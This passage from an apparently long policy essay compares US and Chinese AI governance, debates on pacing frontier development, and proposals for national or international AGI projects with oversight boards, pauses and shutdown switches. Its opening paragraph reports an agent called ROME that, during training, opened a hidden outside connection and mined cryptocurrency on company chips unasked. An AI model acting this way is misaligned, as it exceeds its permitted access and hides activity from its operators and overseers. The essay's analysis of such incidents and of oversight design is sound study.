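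Chinese developers have had accidents as well. Researchers working with Alibaba reported in a technical paper that, during training, an agent called ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency, without being asked to do either. The cloud provider's firewall flagged the activity. Chinese researchers can evidently publish some embarrassing results, but it is hard to know how many others they withhold.

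### The dispute over pacing

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call.

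In November, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" proposed a law for frontier developers. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning the regulator would end up serving the companies it regulates.

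Parts of the plan could well favour established companies. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost roughly the same for every developer, so they take a bigger share of a small developer's budget. The waiting period, by contrast, would most hurt the developer with the strongest model, which may be Anthropic, and a foreign rival less than 90 days behind could use the time to overtake it. The government's power to block training would also apply to Anthropic, which had already lost two products for more than two weeks under the June order.

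Capture can also come from weakening a rule. Sacks and the companies helped cut the government's access to new models from 90 days to 30, a change Sacks welcomed because developers could comply without delaying a release. A company's support for or opposition to a rule is therefore weak evidence of whether the rule protects the public. Better evidence is who appoints the evaluators, whether they can publish their findings, and whether small developers of less dangerous models are exempt.

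The leaders who want common rules are also competing with each other. A developer that fears a catastrophe wants everyone to slow down together, but so does one that only fears losing its lead if it slows down alone. Because their public statements would sound much the same, actions that put a developer at a disadvantage are better evidence of its motives. OpenAI's pauses are therefore better evidence than Altman's support for a slowdown. Anthropic could provide similar evidence by observing its proposed waiting period before any law requires it.

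### What two mixed systems can show

Comparing the United States with China can't show whether markets or states develop AI more safely, because both countries combine private developers with heavy state involvement. American companies also have more computing power and, on most measures, stronger models, so they would probably have more frontier AI accidents even if developers in both countries were equally careful.

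The United States and China have very different governments, but they have used similar powers for similar purposes. Both acted quickly when they thought a foreigner might obtain valuable technology, as in the June order and the Manus deal, and both left the safety of internal training largely to the companies. China has not made inspection of training a condition of development, although its one-party government could do so more easily than the American government could. The United States hasn't done so either, despite elections, a free press and many public warnings in 2026.

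Comparing how the same company behaves under different laws would be more informative. OpenAI sells its models in Europe, where it has to report serious incidents involving the riskiest ones, and in Australia, where it doesn't have to yet. If it starts reporting to Australia within days once a new law there takes effect, while countries without such a law still wait months, it will be hard to attribute the difference to competition or ownership, because neither will have changed.

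## What a government-run AI project would change

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its *2024 Report to Congress*. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. Three months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

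Others want public control for nearly the opposite reason. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs shouldn't control it. The R Street Institute objects in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people make such demands in every technological revolution. That is true, but it doesn't show that the demands are always wrong. The commission and Ackerman would both move AI towards public control, but a government that takes over AI to win a race will probably run it less cautiously than one that does so to prevent a disaster.

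### Five proposals

The commission wanted Congress to offer long-term contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The companies could stay separate, so the programme might become a publicly funded race between contractors.

A single national project would merge the leading developers or shut down all but one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a president might do this through the Defense Production Act, which puts government orders ahead of private ones. The government could claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though this reading of the law is controversial.

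In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and companies. The allies would contribute money, electricity, researchers and their control over the chip supply, since a Dutch company makes the essential chipmaking machines and a Taiwanese one makes most of the best chips. Belfield models the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, which is notorious for delays and overspending.

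Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which the philosopher William MacAskill published in January 2026, proposes more shared control. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, through which governments jointly owned communications satellites. Nine countries would found it, and others, including China, could buy shares. Members would need the project's permission to train a model elsewhere with more than 10²⁷ operations. Unlike CERN, the project would keep its main results secret.

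The mildest proposal would add a cautious public developer and leave the private companies in place. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* offers the Tennessee Valley Authority as a precedent, but that agency got Congress to exempt one of its dams after losing in court.

| | Commission's programme | Single national project | Allied partnership | International project | Cautious public developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
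| Rivals at home | Several contractors | None | None | None above the computing limit | One more than now |
| Rivalry abroad | Probably more | Probably more | Continues with non-members | Ends only if China joins | Little change |
| Who bears financial losses | Taxpayers and investors | Taxpayers | Members' taxpayers and investors | Shareholding countries and companies | Taxpayers for the public developer, investors for the rest |
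| Secrecy | High | Highest | High, but allies know more | High, but members know more | Low, if it publishes its work |
| Who inspects | The government that pays | The government that owns it | Mainly the United States | Member governments | Whoever inspects the companies |
| Concentration of power | Higher than now | Highest | High, mostly American | High, but shared | Slightly lower than now |

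People harmed by an accident might find it harder to get compensation from a public project than from a private developer, which they can sue for as much as it owns. Nobody can sue the American government without its consent, and the law that gives this consent excludes claims over policy decisions. In 1987 a federal appeals court relied on that exclusion to reject claims from people who had lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada. Congress voted to compensate them three years later.

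### Five firms and one foreign rival

The main argument for a single project is that it ends the commercial race at home. How much this helps depends on what happens abroad. Suppose five American firms are racing one foreign project. With the values from the earlier worked example (V = 1, D = 10 and k = 0.1), six rivals produce a 29% risk of catastrophe. If the government merges the five firms, two rivals remain and the risk falls to 20%. In that example, the risk disappears only when one developer is left in the world.

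The 20% figure assumes that the merged project is no faster than the foreign one. If the merged project keeps the computers of all five firms, so that each unit of effort on speed counts five times as much, the same model gives an overall risk of 16%. The merged project can be more careful because it is ahead, and runs a 13% risk if it wins. The foreign project takes more chances to catch up, and runs a 24% risk if it wins. But if the foreign government responds by merging its own developers and draws level, the overall risk returns to 20%.

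The merger may also change the other values. If both governments counted half of the worldwide loss as their own instead of a tenth, the risk would fall to 8%. If they also valued winning four times as highly as the firms did, the risk would be 18%. A foreign state is probably also a more hostile rival than a domestic firm, and hostility makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

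These figures cover only accidents, so they leave out the risk that the winner uses AGI to seize power. They also assume that the merged project is as competent as the firms were and that inspection stays the same.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, gives reasons to doubt that merging Western AGI projects would reduce the race with China. It argues that pooling computers could give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause, but that China would probably respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the technology. A president who had created the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to stop. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

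Supporters of a race can answer that an American project would not make China hurry more, because China will go as fast as it can whatever the United States does. But the atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. Stalin had a small bomb project during the war, and two weeks after Hiroshima he set up a committee with sweeping powers to speed it up.

### More projects, more chances

In the discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a reader replying to Forethought gave a reason to prefer fewer projects even if nobody races. Each project that builds AGI could produce a disastrous system, and one could be enough for catastrophe. If each project independently has a 5% chance of disaster, the chance that at least one of five projects ends in disaster is about 23%.

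One of the original authors replied that a single good project could also save everyone, by finding a way to make AI safe or by proving that current methods are dangerous. If each project has a 40% chance of finding a solution, five independent projects have a 92% chance that at least one does. But rivals would have to adopt the solution, and the reader pointed out that companies are reluctant to give away valuable secrets. The author thought the benefit of extra attempts outweighed the risk for now, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

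By the end of the exchange, the reader and the author had both changed their views a little. The reader had become more hopeful about experiments that could reveal dangerous behaviour. The author had become more worried about racing and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

Another reader expected a single project to slow progress considerably, and thought this was the most important point in its favour. The reader cited nuclear fusion, where supporters of one reactor design won most of the government funding for decades. Others replied that fusion was slow because it needed better magnets and computers. Even if a single project did slow progress, bureaucracy could slow safety research as much as everything else.

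The race model gives a cautious public developer a more limited role. An article from the University of Chicago (2026) explains that rivals should slow down if one developer convincingly commits to safety, and points to Switzerland as a country trying something similar. Suppose a public developer replaces one of the two firms in the worked example and always devotes 5% of its effort to speed. The remaining firm cuts its risk from 20% to 12%, partly because its winning would now displace a safer developer, and the overall risk falls from 20% to 10%. But if the same public developer joins five existing firms, the overall risk falls only from 29% to 28%. A public developer with little chance of winning barely affects the others, so it would need a lot of computing power to make much difference.

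### Security at the price of secrecy

Governments are better than companies at guarding secrets. Belfield cites a RAND scale of five security levels. No AI company had reached the third level in 2024, so none could be expected to stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees. The highest levels require windowless offices, intrusive background checks and limits on foreign travel. A company that imposed these measures alone would lose staff to its rivals, but a government could impose them on everyone.

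The American government could protect AI companies' models without merging the companies. The Forethought author expected it to be able to protect between two and five projects well. A reader argued in the discussion that several projects are easier to steal from than one, because thieves need to break into only one of them. If a single project has a 50% chance of having its model stolen, and each of three smaller ones has a 33% chance, the chance that at least one of the three loses its model is 70%. This assumes that the thefts are independent and that a single project doesn't attract much more determined spies. A centralised, secret project can still leak, as the Manhattan Project did when Klaus Fuchs gave its designs to the Soviet Union.

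The same secrecy would keep information from people who might notice a danger. Belfield notes that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from the vice-president and most of Congress. Officials at Hanford, which the project built, hid the site's releases for four decades. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would also make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. In 2026 AI companies could check their own records after reading about a rival's accident. A single classified project would have no domestic rivals to learn from, and its secrecy would prevent foreign rivals from learning from it.

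Secrecy can also make a race seem closer than it is. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed its haste on mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress. A classified AI project would let its managers exaggerate China's progress when they wanted more money or fewer delays, and few outsiders could correct them.

### How Belfield ranks the choices

Belfield's paper describes four institutions that could work together. National regulators would eventually approve the largest training runs in advance. An international agency would check the regulators, and a chip agreement would deny the best chips to countries that refused to take part. An allied partnership would do the training itself. Belfield ranks the partnership against private companies and a single national project on seven criteria.

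| Criterion | Private companies | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people accept it as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure: outsiders can't steal the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: it tests AI rigorously before use | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: it avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: it is unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by the developer | 2 | 3 | 1 |
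| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and they don't show how large the gaps are. Still, the ranks add up to 16 for both private companies and a national project, and to 10 for the allied partnership. Even this researcher, who advocates government involvement, therefore doesn't find nationalisation clearly better than private development.

The partnership is rated highly on safety and misuse because it is supposed to have several decision-makers. But Belfield expects the American government to make the final decisions, while allies and companies are informed and consulted. They could threaten to leave, which would matter while the project needed their chips and money, but the threat would be much weaker once the project had AGI.

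### Power in fewer hands

The heads of a few AI companies already make decisions that could affect millions of people. War on the Rocks compares this power to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Nationalising AI could give the president both powers.

Forethought concludes that a single project is "probably net bad", though it describes this judgement as very uncertain. Its main reason is that a single project would remove the checks that competition provides. Rival developers have the expertise to spot wrongdoing at a competitor and a motive to expose it. They also have to sell access to their models, which spreads the benefits, whereas a monopoly could keep its best system for itself. The monopoly's staff could secretly train the system to favour a small group, and few independent experts would be able to detect this. Legal checks could limit these dangers,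 but a government can abandon them more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

The objection applies to private monopolies too. If one company gained a decisive lead, competitors would no longer restrain it, and the public might prefer an elected government to an unelected chief executive. Forethought proposes preventing any lead from becoming decisive, for example by making the leader sell slightly older models to its rivals. That might preserve competition, but it would also help more developers approach the frontier, which is dangerous if the urn argument is right.

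### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a single US AI project safer, without taking a position on whether the country should have one. The recommendations draw on semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares topics but can depart from them. The paper describes the interviewees only as experts in AI safety and governance and doesn't give their names or number, so readers can't tell how widely experts agree with the recommendations.

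| Feature | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical teams report regularly, after each large increase in computing power, and when a model shows a dangerous ability |
| Pauses | Any technical employee can halt a training run, but longer halts need approval from above |
| Oversight board | Technical experts with powers from Congress approve or reject major steps |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe |
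| Intelligence and crisis planning | A body separate from the developers tracks foreign progress and prepares for emergencies |
| Verification research | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a future treaty |
| Plan for automated research | The board limits how far AI systems may speed up or control AI research |

A warning from a junior engineer would have to reach the top quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of a system for urgent intelligence that the government set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. Staff who disagreed with a decision could also appeal anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it.

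At each major stage, such as the start of training or the first internal use, the developers would have to make a safety case. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Developers would therefore have to prove that a step was safe. NASA's managers reversed this standard on the night before Challenger's launch, when they expected engineers to prove that launching was unsafe.

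Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more capable than current ones, so following these rules would delay AGI. That delay would conflict with the commission's purpose. If the board said no, a government that founded the project to win a race would have a strong reason to weaken it.

### Who would enforce the safeguards

The board is supposed to solve the problem of a government inspecting itself. This can work, as in France, where the nuclear regulator shut down reactors belonging to a state-controlled company. But Hastings-Woodhouse wrote before the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling that presidents can dismiss many commissioners at will. The ruling puts in doubt the job protection of commissioners at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the paper's models for the board. A president could replace board members until enough of them approved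 the next training run.

Inspectors general, the auditors inside federal agencies, have a similar weakness. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing a special inspector general with technical staff for the project. But in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

Congress has a stronger tool in the budget. It could release money for each large training run only after the board had approved the run, so a deadlock would stop the work. It could also give a few of its members full access to the project and extend whistleblower protection to the internal appeals, which existing law may not cover. These measures would work only while Congress was willing to refuse money to a project that the president called vital to national security.

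A rival government would need its own evidence that the project had paused. The verification laboratory could help provide it, but China would also have to accept checks on its developers. The concentration of power is harder to address from inside the project, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves it outside the paper's scope. In an article on a single Western project, Forethought suggests limiting such a project to basic training and safety tests, and letting several companies adapt and sell its models. Courts and competition authorities would have to protect those companies if the government later wanted to take over their business.

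MacAskill's plan relies less on promises. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model, and the leaders of every founding country could use a switch to shut down the data centres. MacAskill has since become less sure that the world needs such a project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

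The plan also concedes that the United States might reject the shared switches. In a milder version, each founder could destroy only its own chips. If the United States owned the half of the computing power on American soil, the other founders could together cripple the project but not stop it.
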